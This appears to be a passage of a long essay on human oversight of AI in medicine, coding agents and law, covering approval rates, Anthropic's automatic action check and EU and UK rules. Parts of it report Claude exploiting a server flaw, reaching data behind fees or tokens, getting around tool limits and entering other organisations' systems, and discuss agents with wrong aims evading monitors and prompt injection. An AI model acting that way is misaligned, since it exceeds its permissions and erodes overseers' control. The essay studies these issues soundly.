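To do better, a doctor needs evidence that doesn't come from the AI. One of the planted errors in Lahore was a diagnosis of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, supported by a muscle test that wasn't in the patient's file. A physician could have discovered this by checking the file. The AI's own explanation is a weaker check because it comes from the same source as the judgement. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* likewise could not find their navigation error by consulting the faulty receiver again.

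The doctor also needs to know how often the AI is right about this kind of case, and how often their own judgement is right. A specialist who has seen hundreds of patients with a rare rash has better grounds for overruling the AI than a trainee who has seen none. Hospitals could measure this by recording disagreements and checking later who was right, but doctors seldom get such feedback.

### When two do better than one

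In the pooled experiments, according to MIT Sloan, pairing people with AI tended to help mainly where the people were better than the AI to begin with, and in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing. A person who is better at the task is presumably also better at judging when to use the AI's answer. Doctors are becoming less likely to be better than the AI, at least at diagnosis from written cases.

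Combining human and AI judgements can also improve accuracy when people and machines make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Groups of several people and several AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because their errors tended to cancel out. The researchers combined diagnoses that each person and model made separately, so no doctor had to decide whether to accept an AI's diagnosis.

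A doctor's judgement is easier to combine with an AI's when the answer is a list, because a doctor can add a blood test to a plan without removing anything but has to abandon one diagnosis to accept another. Wu and colleagues calculated that if their physicians had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 made to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

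*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies in which teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other, so the timing may matter too.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but giving them its output did not improve their average accuracy because they gave it too little weight. The output helped when they were unsure and the AI's confidence was high, but they did worse with it when the AI's confidence was low. Rajpurkar proposed that the AI read the cases where its confidence is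 high and clinicians read the rest, with AI help only when they are unsure.

### Dividing the cases

Rajpurkar's proposal avoids both errors in the cases the AI handles, because nobody is there to overrule the AI or defer to it. The risk moves to deciding who handles which case. Three programmes have made that decision in different ways.

In Sweden's MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. In ordinary breast screening there, two radiologists read each one. In the trial, an AI scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University.

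*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or ordinary screening. The researchers looked at cancers that appeared between screenings, because some of these are cancers that the readers missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay (2026). The AI arrangement also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ecancer.

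News reports described the trial's result as a 12% reduction in later cancers. That is about 82 compared with 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that the new arrangement was no worse, and it did.

The arrangement also changes how often readers encounter cancer. Mammograms with high scores contain many more cancers than average, which should make the two readers less likely to miss them. The single reader of the low-scoring mammograms should be more likely to miss a cancer, because cancer is even rarer there than in ordinary screening. That reader may add little, and a later trial could test whether those mammograms need a person at all.

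Eye screening has already removed the person from most cases. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It works like this:

1. A member of staff at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes.
2. If the photographs are too poor to judge, the staff take them again or refer the patient.
3. If the system finds more than mild damage, the patient goes to an eye specialist.
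4. Otherwise the patient comes back for another test in a year.

In its main trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes, the system caught 87% of those with more than mild damage and correctly cleared 91% of the others. No specialist sees the photographs of the people it wrongly clears. But the damage usually develops slowly, so the next yearly test gives most of them another chance to be diagnosed. This is close to Bainbridge's case of a process that can safely wait. Many people with diabetes would also otherwise have no eye test.

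In January 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI made by the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor's approval. The system confirms who the patient is, checks for reasons not to renew and passes uncertain cases to clinicians, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). The pilot excludes high-risk drugs. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which they check a random sample of about 10%.

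The 250 reviews give only a rough upper limit on the error rate. Even if the physicians found no errors, the true rate could still be about 1.2%, by the same statistical rule as for deaths in self-driving cars. The later sampling is meant to show whether the system is getting worse. It won't protect most patients, since nine out of ten errors would fall outside the sample.

Early results suggested the programme was working, but clinicians responsible for medical licensing in Utah said it had blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026).

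All three arrangements depend on the system identifying which cases are hard. If it is confident in a mistaken decision, the case gets less human attention than one it marks as doubtful, or none at all. The Utah system, for example, can't account for a kidney problem that is missing from its information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. It compares the system's information with what is usually available when a prescription is renewed elsewhere. That is the right comparison, because a busy doctor may not read the whole record either.

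An AI can express doubt and still sort cases poorly. In the skin-disease study, the search system rated its evidence as sufficient for only 45.5% of the original questions, and the physicians saw only questions that passed this filter. A hospital could send the questions that failed it to a doctor. But the AI was still wrong on about one in eight of the questions the physicians saw, so the filter alone would be too weak for serious decisions.

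Dividing the cases also leaves clinicians, like the robotaxi companies' remote agents, with mostly the harder problems, though they get regular practice on them. Trainees may suffer more, because they have traditionally learned from the easy cases that the machine now takes.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors perform without AI once they have started using it. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. The doctors then used it for some patients but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

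Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when working without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of patients. That is a drop of 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

The study could not show that AI caused the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said other factors might have influenced the result. The number of colonoscopies rose sharply after AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had it. Loss of skill doesn't easily explain that figure, since the AI was helping them. A heavier workload or a change in the patients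 could explain both that figure and the fall. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, though they could have got into the habit of waiting for the AI to highlight something.

If AI did cause part of the fall, the finding is a particular problem for advocates of active involvement, because these doctors were already actively involved. They steered the instrument, watched the screen and decided what to remove, while the AI only pointed things out. Doing the work may therefore not be enough to preserve a person's skill if the machine helps every time.

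It would also mean that today's trials overestimate how well future doctors can serve as a fallback. Most participants learned medicine without AI and can still form their own opinion, just as the first automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand. A doctor trained with AI from the start may be less able to check it. *P* in the formula for disagreements would then shrink, because the doctor would be right and the machine wrong in fewer cases.

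This would strengthen the argument for letting the AI decide alone, but it would also make that decision harder to reverse. A hospital might have to go back to its doctors because of a faulty update, a new disease or a supplier that goes out of business. It can switch off the software in a day, but training radiologists takes years, and those who could teach them may have retired. A hospital that automates a task completely should therefore budget for keeping some people able to do it, or accept that it may not be able to reverse the decision.

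One way to keep doctors skilled is to have them regularly work without AI, but this may harm patients. In the Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it. If the AI accounts for the whole difference, working without it would mean missing adenomas in about three more patients out of every hundred. Doctors could instead commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, as in the skin-disease study. They would practise on every case, and patients would still benefit from the AI. This would work for an X-ray or a written case, but would be harder in a colonoscopy, where the AI marks the picture while the doctor is still looking.

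## Should people approve what AI agents do?

The AI systems in the medical trials gave an opinion, and nothing happened to a patient until somebody acted on it. An AI agent acts by itself, using tools to do things such as run code or send messages. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells an agent for programmers called Claude Code.

Suppose an online shop has charged some of its customers twice. The owner asks an agent to find those customers, refund them and fix the fault. The agent works in a loop:

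1. The model reads the request and a record of everything done so far.
2. It chooses one action, such as searching the payment records.
3. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result.
4. The model reads the result and chooses again, until it finishes the job or stops to ask a question.

The whole job might take three hundred actions. The obvious precaution is to have the owner approve each action between steps 2 and 3, before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before every file change and command, so users could not start a large task and walk away.

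The owner is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because the agent can't continue without them. But the owner's job is much like the night operator's. Nearly all the requests are harmless, and each shows a single command with little of what led up to it. A dangerous command can look much like the two hundred before it. Unlike the operator, the owner has time to think, but the agent is idle until they decide.

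### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Claude Code's users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% were bad. The number of dangerous commands people stop matters more.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, and replaced one approval request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% of those early in a session, but only about 5% of those after fifty or more requests. People may have stopped reading as the requests piled up, though the testers who got through fifty requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

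The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and the code wasn't theirs. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. Still, developers would have to do several times better than the testers for their approval to be much of a safeguard.

By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point turned off approval requests, either entirely or for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off.

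Supervision also changes with experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed.

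In Baum and Laux's terms, these users have gone from being a gate to being a switch, which may take just as much mental effort. Their interruptions don't show that people catch dangerous actions. People most often interrupted to supply technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to, so he can't be following any of them closely.

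### What an automatic check catches

In August 2026 Anthropic replaced most approval requests with an automatic check by default in new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A separate model reviews potentially harmful actions before they run and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. If the check keeps blocking the agent, Claude Code goes back to requesting approval.

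The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the check let through, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. The testers tended to miss the same commands as the check, catching only 5% of those it missed, compared with 13.6% of all the planted commands.

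Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check, it found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence, because users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The check did less well on a harder test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes 52 real actions that went beyond what the agent's user wanted. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

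This suggests that the machine can't easily take over the person's job of deciding what an instruction covers. If the shop's owner writes "sort out the double charges", only the owner knows whether that includes sending refunds today. Anthropic also says the check is no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

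### Better decisions or fewer interruptions?

Claude Code's users treat plans quite differently from single commands, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. This is the best evidence for active involvement with agents, in which people decide on the plan, what the agent may access or change, and whether the result is good enough. But it doesn't show that people catch errors in plans, because they may reject a plan after changing their minds, and Anthropic doesn't report any test with errors planted in plans.

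In *AI and the ironies of automation*, a pair of essays applying Bainbridge's paper to AI agents, Friedrichsen doubts that people can review agents' plans well. He writes that the plans often run to more than 50 or 100 lines, all in the same confident tone, with the occasional serious mistake buried somewhere in the middle. He calls this "probably the worst UI and UX possible" for someone who has to catch rare errors. He also points out that companies buy agents for their speed. A reviewer must therefore either understand the work faster than a person could have done it, or slow the agent down to human speed.

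A shorter plan would help with the first problem, but the second is harder. Friedrichsen adds another, which is that people who used to do the work now have to direct it. This is a kind of leadership, and he has not seen anyone receive training for it. He thinks agents should work unsupervised only where some errors are acceptable, and that this probably excludes software development. But supervisors miss errors too, and one who stops 13.6% of dangerous commands may not lower an unacceptable error rate by much.

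In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make the broadest case for limiting autonomy. They describe five levels of agent. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, people decide which functions exist, and the system decides which to use, when and how. At the fifth, the system writes and runs new code. The researchers reviewed the benefits and risks that people ascribe to agents and concluded that the risks grow as users give up control. They want developers to stop short of the fifth level, set clear boundaries and build reliable ways to override an agent.

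The paper's conclusion permits more than its title suggests. An agent that worked all night with a fixed set of tools would be at the fourth level, even if nobody watched it. Coding agents are harder to place. They write and run new code, which puts them at the fifth level, but the paper elsewhere reserves "fully autonomous" for systems that do so "beyond predefined constraints". If a locked-down copy of the shop's software counts as a constraint, an agent could work there without approvals under the paper's conclusion. The analysis is conceptual, so it can't show how much risk each level adds.

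Microsoft takes a similar position in its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft it opened to public consultation in September 2026. The 37-page document is meant to keep people in meaningful control and to guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, presented it as a sort of constitution for those models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). Because the draft is meant for future models, there is no evidence yet of how well a model would follow it.

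People who would drop routine approval rely on three other protections: the agent has access only to what the task needs, software checks its actions, and the system keeps copies so that people can undo most mistakes. If the shop's agent can read payment records but not change them, it can't delete one, whether or not the owner is paying attention. Anthropic argues that laws requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that what matters is whether people can monitor an agent and step in.

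The two positions overlap a good deal, since Mitchell and colleagues also want firm boundaries and Anthropic's users still decide on plans. Neither requires a person to click through three hundred requests. They differ more on how far to trust an agent within its boundaries, and advocates of full automation can point to driverless cars as a reason for more trust.

### How much is an agent like a robotaxi?

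A robotaxi does one job on streets its developer has chosen, but the same AI agent may repair a payment page in the morning and book a hotel in the afternoon. Mitchell's later paper therefore expresses doubt that anyone can list an agent's possible failures in advance. The shop can still limit the damage by restricting the agent's access, but this works less well when the task itself requires dangerous access, as issuing refunds does.

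Waymo could also compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, because police record crashes. Nobody keeps a comparable count of how often employees refund the wrong customer or delete the wrong file. The testers' 13.6% is a baseline only for approving work, so an automatic check can easily beat it even if the agent is less safe than a careful employee doing the same job.

Stopping seems easier for an agent than for a car, because software that pauses mid-search doesn't block a junction. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public service are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 in its sample of nearly a million. Some jobs are also unsafe to leave half done, such as a batch of refunds with no record of which have gone out.

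A more serious problem is that agents don't always stop when they should. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of unintended action on real websites and systems. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its web tool. A summary on a Korean programming forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), explains that in most cases the agent could not finish the task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. The tasks were ordinary, such as searching the web and filling in forms.

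Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It thought clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of them, but acknowledged that vague tasks are common in everyday use. A robotaxi's safe stop is part of how it drives, but an agent also needs limits enforced from outside, because it may treat a restriction as an obstacle to its task.

Finally, evidence of reliability is harder to gather for agents than for Waymo's cars. Waymo could drive millions of fairly similar miles, whereas agents' tasks vary widely and developers often replace the models. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that these models can produce different results in similar situations, so one perfect test run of the refund job would not prove much about the next run.

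People also try to trick agents, for example by planting instructions in a web page. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attempts succeeded against its newest models with the automatic check on. But only 0.09% succeeded with the check off, so this test gives little evidence of how much the check adds. A separate exercise, using attacks designed to find the check's weaknesses, reduced its miss rate from 12% to 7%. Attackers will keep adapting, so good results against old attacks may not hold for new ones.

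Agents therefore match robotaxis on some of these points only in narrow settings. A company could make a case much like Waymo's if it gives an agent the same kind of task thousands of times, restricts the agent's access, and has a record of the errors people made when they did the work. A general assistant with access to somebody's email and bank account is far from meeting these conditions.

### What if the agent has the wrong aim?

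A safety driver is there in case the car makes a mistake, such as failing to see a cyclist. A person supervising an agent may also be there in case the agent is pursuing something other than what its user asked for. This is the most important difference between the two jobs, because an agent could carry out every step competently and still do harm.

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may take more initiative than the user wanted, misjudge what an action will affect, follow instructions planted by an outsider, or pursue a goal of its own. The company said it did not see the last in practice, though it tests every model for it.

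In the cases Anthropic disclosed in October, Claude seems to have taken too much initiative, since it was usually working around a restriction to finish its assigned task. But someone who saw only its actions might not be able to tell whether it was doing that or pursuing a goal of its own.

If an agent had the wrong aim, its failures might cluster where nobody was checking, so a long record of good behaviour under observation would be weaker evidence of safety than Waymo's mileage. An automatic check built on a similar model might have the same problem, and we could put little trust in the agent's own explanation. These risks strengthen the case for keeping people involved, even where an automatic check catches far more ordinary mistakes than they do.

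It does not strengthen the case for step-by-step approval. The testers missed most of the clearly dangerous commands, and an agent with the wrong aim could seek approval for actions that look routine. Mitchell and colleagues offer a better model of human control: the response to a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on the way. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. They had a single momentous question to answer and could use evidence that didn't come from the faulty machine.

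For an agent, the equivalent is to have people control what it can access, keep records it can't alter and investigate when something looks odd. People need machines even to investigate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude got into other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been given false information that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so the original mistake was in the set-up. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. Anthropic found the fourth in a batch that search had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these, which Claude itself reviewed.

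No group of people could have read all the records. But using Claude to look for misconduct by Claude is more reasonable when the concern is mistakes than when the concern is that the checker and the agent share a wrong aim. People could reduce that weakness by reading a random sample themselves and having another company's model search the same records.

### Refunding twelve hundred customers

The shop can now sort the agent's work into steps to automate, steps to approve and steps to forbid. Suppose about 1,200 customers paid twice, and the fault is still there.

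| Step | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the faulty payment option | Automate | Waiting may overcharge more people, and switching it back on is easy |
| Search the payment records | Automate | With read-only access, a bad search costs only time |
| Write and test a repair in a copy of the shop's software | Automate | The owner can throw the copy away |
| Decide who counts as overcharged | Approve | Only the owner knows what the shop wants to do about unclear cases |
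| Refund the customers on the list | Approve the list and total | Money is hard to recover once it has gone out |
| Put the repair on the live site | Approve | A mistake could affect every customer |
| Email the customers | Approve the text and the list | Nobody can unsend the emails |
| Delete or edit payment records | Forbid | The shop needs them to correct any other mistake |
| Use passwords the agent happens to find | Forbid | The owner never agreed to that access |
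| Change its own permissions or monitoring | Forbid | The other limits depend on them |

The owner makes four decisions instead of three hundred, and each is about something the owner understands. For the refunds, the owner can compare the agent's total with the payment company's report of duplicate charges, which the agent can't alter. Once the owner approves the list, the payments can go out automatically. The payment system should refuse any refund larger than the duplicate charge. It could also send the first twenty refunds one day early, which leaves time to stop the rest if anyone complains.

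The first row follows Bainbridge's advice to stop automatically where stopping is simple and cheap. It would belong under "approve" if the faulty option were the only way to pay, since switching it off would then close the shop. The live repair may not need the owner's approval if the shop can test it on a few customers and reverse it within seconds, and the owner may not understand the code well enough to judge it anyway. Similarly, the engineer with several sessions open automates all his coding but reviews each step when the work involves other teams.

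Forbidding a step has to mean denying the agent the access needed to take it, not just telling the agent not to. In most of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October, Claude worked around a restriction. If a payment record needs editing, a person can do it separately.

Approvals can also become careless. An owner who approves a refund list every Monday for a year and never finds an error will probably stop comparing the totals. The shop could then have software compare each list with the payment company's report, and ask the owner only when the two differ or the total is unusually large.

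## Is there reason to keep a person who does not make the system safer?

The shop's owner answers to customers for the refunds, whether or not the owner's approval ever catches a mistake. A human role can therefore be worth having even when it prevents no errors, and counts of crashes or wrong diagnoses aren't enough to decide whether to keep it.

In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to play in an automated decision. Two of them, correcting errors and taking over when the system fails, are meant to make the system work better. The others are giving reasons, respecting the dignity of the people affected, bearing responsibility, showing that something has been done, slowing the system down, keeping a job, and connecting the system with its users. They complain that lawmakers rarely say which role they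 want, which makes it impossible to tell whether the person is useful.

Some of these roles don't require a person in the decision. An employer can keep someone in work without involving them in decisions, and a timer can slow down a trading program as well as a person can. Four reasons are harder to dismiss: somebody should answer for the outcome, the people affected should get a hearing, the public should have grounds for accepting the system, and somebody should be able to stop or change it. Each might require a person in every decision, or only people with authority over the whole system, an arrangement that *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) calls "human-in-command".

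### Who takes the blame?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, but that this protects the technology rather than the person.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. The stall warning added to the confusion because it stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading, and started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American news reports focused on the pilots' failure to understand the situation. A typical one mentioned only further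 down that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

Elish traces the tendency to blame pilots partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the takeover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

Something similar happened after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charging the safety driver. Federal investigators then reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors never charged Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

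The driver deserved some of the blame, since watching the road was her job and police said she had been streaming a television show, but that does not mean she deserved all of it. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because nobody can hold a machine accountable in a way that serves justice. She objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's.

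Her cases are famous accidents that fit the pattern, so they can't show how common it is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known anything was wrong, and investigators had spent months on the case before the public heard about it. People nearby seem most likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public, and when it looks as if they could have prevented it. Someone whose job is to stand by in case a machine fails meets both conditions.

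Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviews 41 policies and finds that public policy can shift blame in the same direction. Twenty of the policies restricted decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stressed that a person has discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect, and that requiring it makes a bad system look acceptable and moves responsibility from the leaders who chose it to frontline staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial-recognition match, their chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, said the technology had not failed and blamed "a horrible investigation".

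Crootof and colleagues suggest a fairer test, under which a person can legitimately be responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. The night operator at the chemical plant lacks the time and much of the information, while a doctor choosing a treatment may have all four. But someone with all four can usually prevent errors too, so accountability is a weak reason to keep a person who can't prevent them.

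Somebody must answer for what an automated system does, but that person doesn't have to be present when it acts. There is a stronger case for holding the people who design or deploy the system responsible, since they can change it. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting legal liability toward them.

### A hearing for the person affected

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to look for fraud. Without human involvement, it flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, and took money from their wages and tax refunds if they did not reply. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, as were 44% of those in which a human reviewer took part. After a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud decision.

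The audit figures don't show how much the reviewers helped, because staff may have seen different kinds of cases. They do show that having a reviewer did not guarantee a sound decision. The people accused also had no real chance to reply before they lost money, and a reviewer in the office could not give them one.

*How AI can Learn from the Law* (Cohen, Babic and Gerke, 2023) proposes bringing in human experts only on appeal. As an invented example, suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a month, of which 300 are wrong, and has enough staff to spend five minutes reviewing each decision. If 500 people appeal, the same staff can spend 100 minutes on each appeal. If those 500 include half of the people who received wrong decisions, 30% of the appeals involve a mistake, compared with 3% of all decisions. Because mistakes would be less rare in the cases they review, reviewers would also be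 less likely to miss them.

The other 150 people with wrong decisions do not benefit from this arrangement. If reviewers correct 90% of the mistakes they see, appeals correct 135 of the 300 mistakes. Checking every decision would be better only if a five-minute check caught more than 45% of the mistakes without adding new ones.

Green objects that a right to human review puts the burden on people who have already suffered harm, many of whom don't know about the right or can't afford to use it. An agency could reduce this problem by delaying the penalty until the appeal is over. It could also review a random sample of the decisions nobody appeals, which would at least let it estimate how many of them are wrong.

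A stronger argument is that letting a machine make an important decision about someone treats that person as an object, even if the decision is correct and they can appeal. The law professor Tal Zarsky calls this view "neo-Luddite". But if it is right, a human must take part in every such decision, which none of the other reasons clearly requires. That human must also do more than sign off, because a clerk who confirms a refusal in ten seconds shows the applicant little respect. The argument is most persuasive for decisions that depend on values and personal circumstances as well as a prediction, such as how long someone should spend in prison.

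### Public acceptance and the power to stop

In a 2021 study that Crootof and colleagues cite, people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. But they cared far more about whether somebody had gathered the data for that particular decision or a third party had compiled it. A token reviewer might also lead people to accept a decision they have good reason to reject, so making a system look legitimate is a poor reason to keep such a reviewer.

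In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on judges' discretion when it allowed them to consult a computer's estimate of the risk that a defendant would reoffend. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because courts have no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to change one, the judge's discretion does not remove the court's worries about the score's accuracy.

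Green proposes that people exercise their authority earlier. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show by experiment that staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology. The city council votes after discussing a department's report at an open meeting. A council can still approve a bad system, and Green concedes that getting the public to take part effectively is an unsolved problem. But this process lets citizens reject a whole system, which a reviewer of individual cases cannot do.

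The power to stop a system also belongs mostly to people who take no part in its individual decisions. A clerk in Michigan might have cancelled one false accusation, but ending the practice took a lawsuit. California's Department of Motor Vehicles took Cruise's driverless cars off the road. But people with that power need to learn what is going wrong, and frontline staff are often the first to notice. That is a reason to have staff who see cases and can report problems, even if the system doesn't wait for their approval.

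### Can better oversight answer the critics?

Green treats the limit of human oversight as an open question. Some evidence in the review is encouraging. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors, and experiments suggest that people do better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's.

Research from 2025 and 2026 adds some support. Answering first helped the physicians in the skin-disease study, and regular requests for help kept drivers in the Munich simulator attentive. But neither a new display for checking AI agents nor an AI course for physicians in Lahore solved the problem.

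Changing what people do therefore looks more promising than training them or giving them a better screen, though the evidence comes from very different tests. The reply to the critics only partly succeeds, because the physicians still did worse than the AI alone and the attentive drivers had less capable cars. Organisations can more easily provide careful human judgement for a few decisions than for all of them, which favours using it for appeals and cases where values matter.

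Better checking would also not answer one of Green's objections. If a city should not be tracking its residents' faces at all, a reviewer who catches every mistaken match makes the tracking work better.

### What European law asks for

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The article therefore requires a person in the decision by default, and an appeal under many of the exceptions.

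This gives organisations an incentive to keep a token reviewer. If a clerk approves every decision without reading it, the organisation can argue that none of them is solely automated, and the applicant may lose the right to demand a proper review. European regulators have said that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. But the law doesn't explain how to judge the quality of a human review, as Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* points out.

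Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, instead requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. For most systems, nobody has to approve each decision. The main exception is systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so the tests Green demands before a system goes into use would fill a gap.

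These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One stated reason is delays in preparing technical standards. Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also weakened a duty that matters for oversight. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

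### Britain's two kinds of self-driving car

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals more directly with blame. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely without anyone monitoring it in case they need to intervene immediately. That excludes Level 2 cars, so a person supervising one remains its driver in law.

The Act then distinguishes cars with a "user-in-charge", who sits where they could take control, from cars without one. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. The company behind the system answers to the regulator, which can fine it or withdraw its authorisation. The user-in-charge keeps other duties, such as making sure the car is insured. On journeys with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes on a driver's duties other than driving. The company behind the system also commits a crime if it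 gives the regulator false safety information, and a manager it has nominated can be guilty too.

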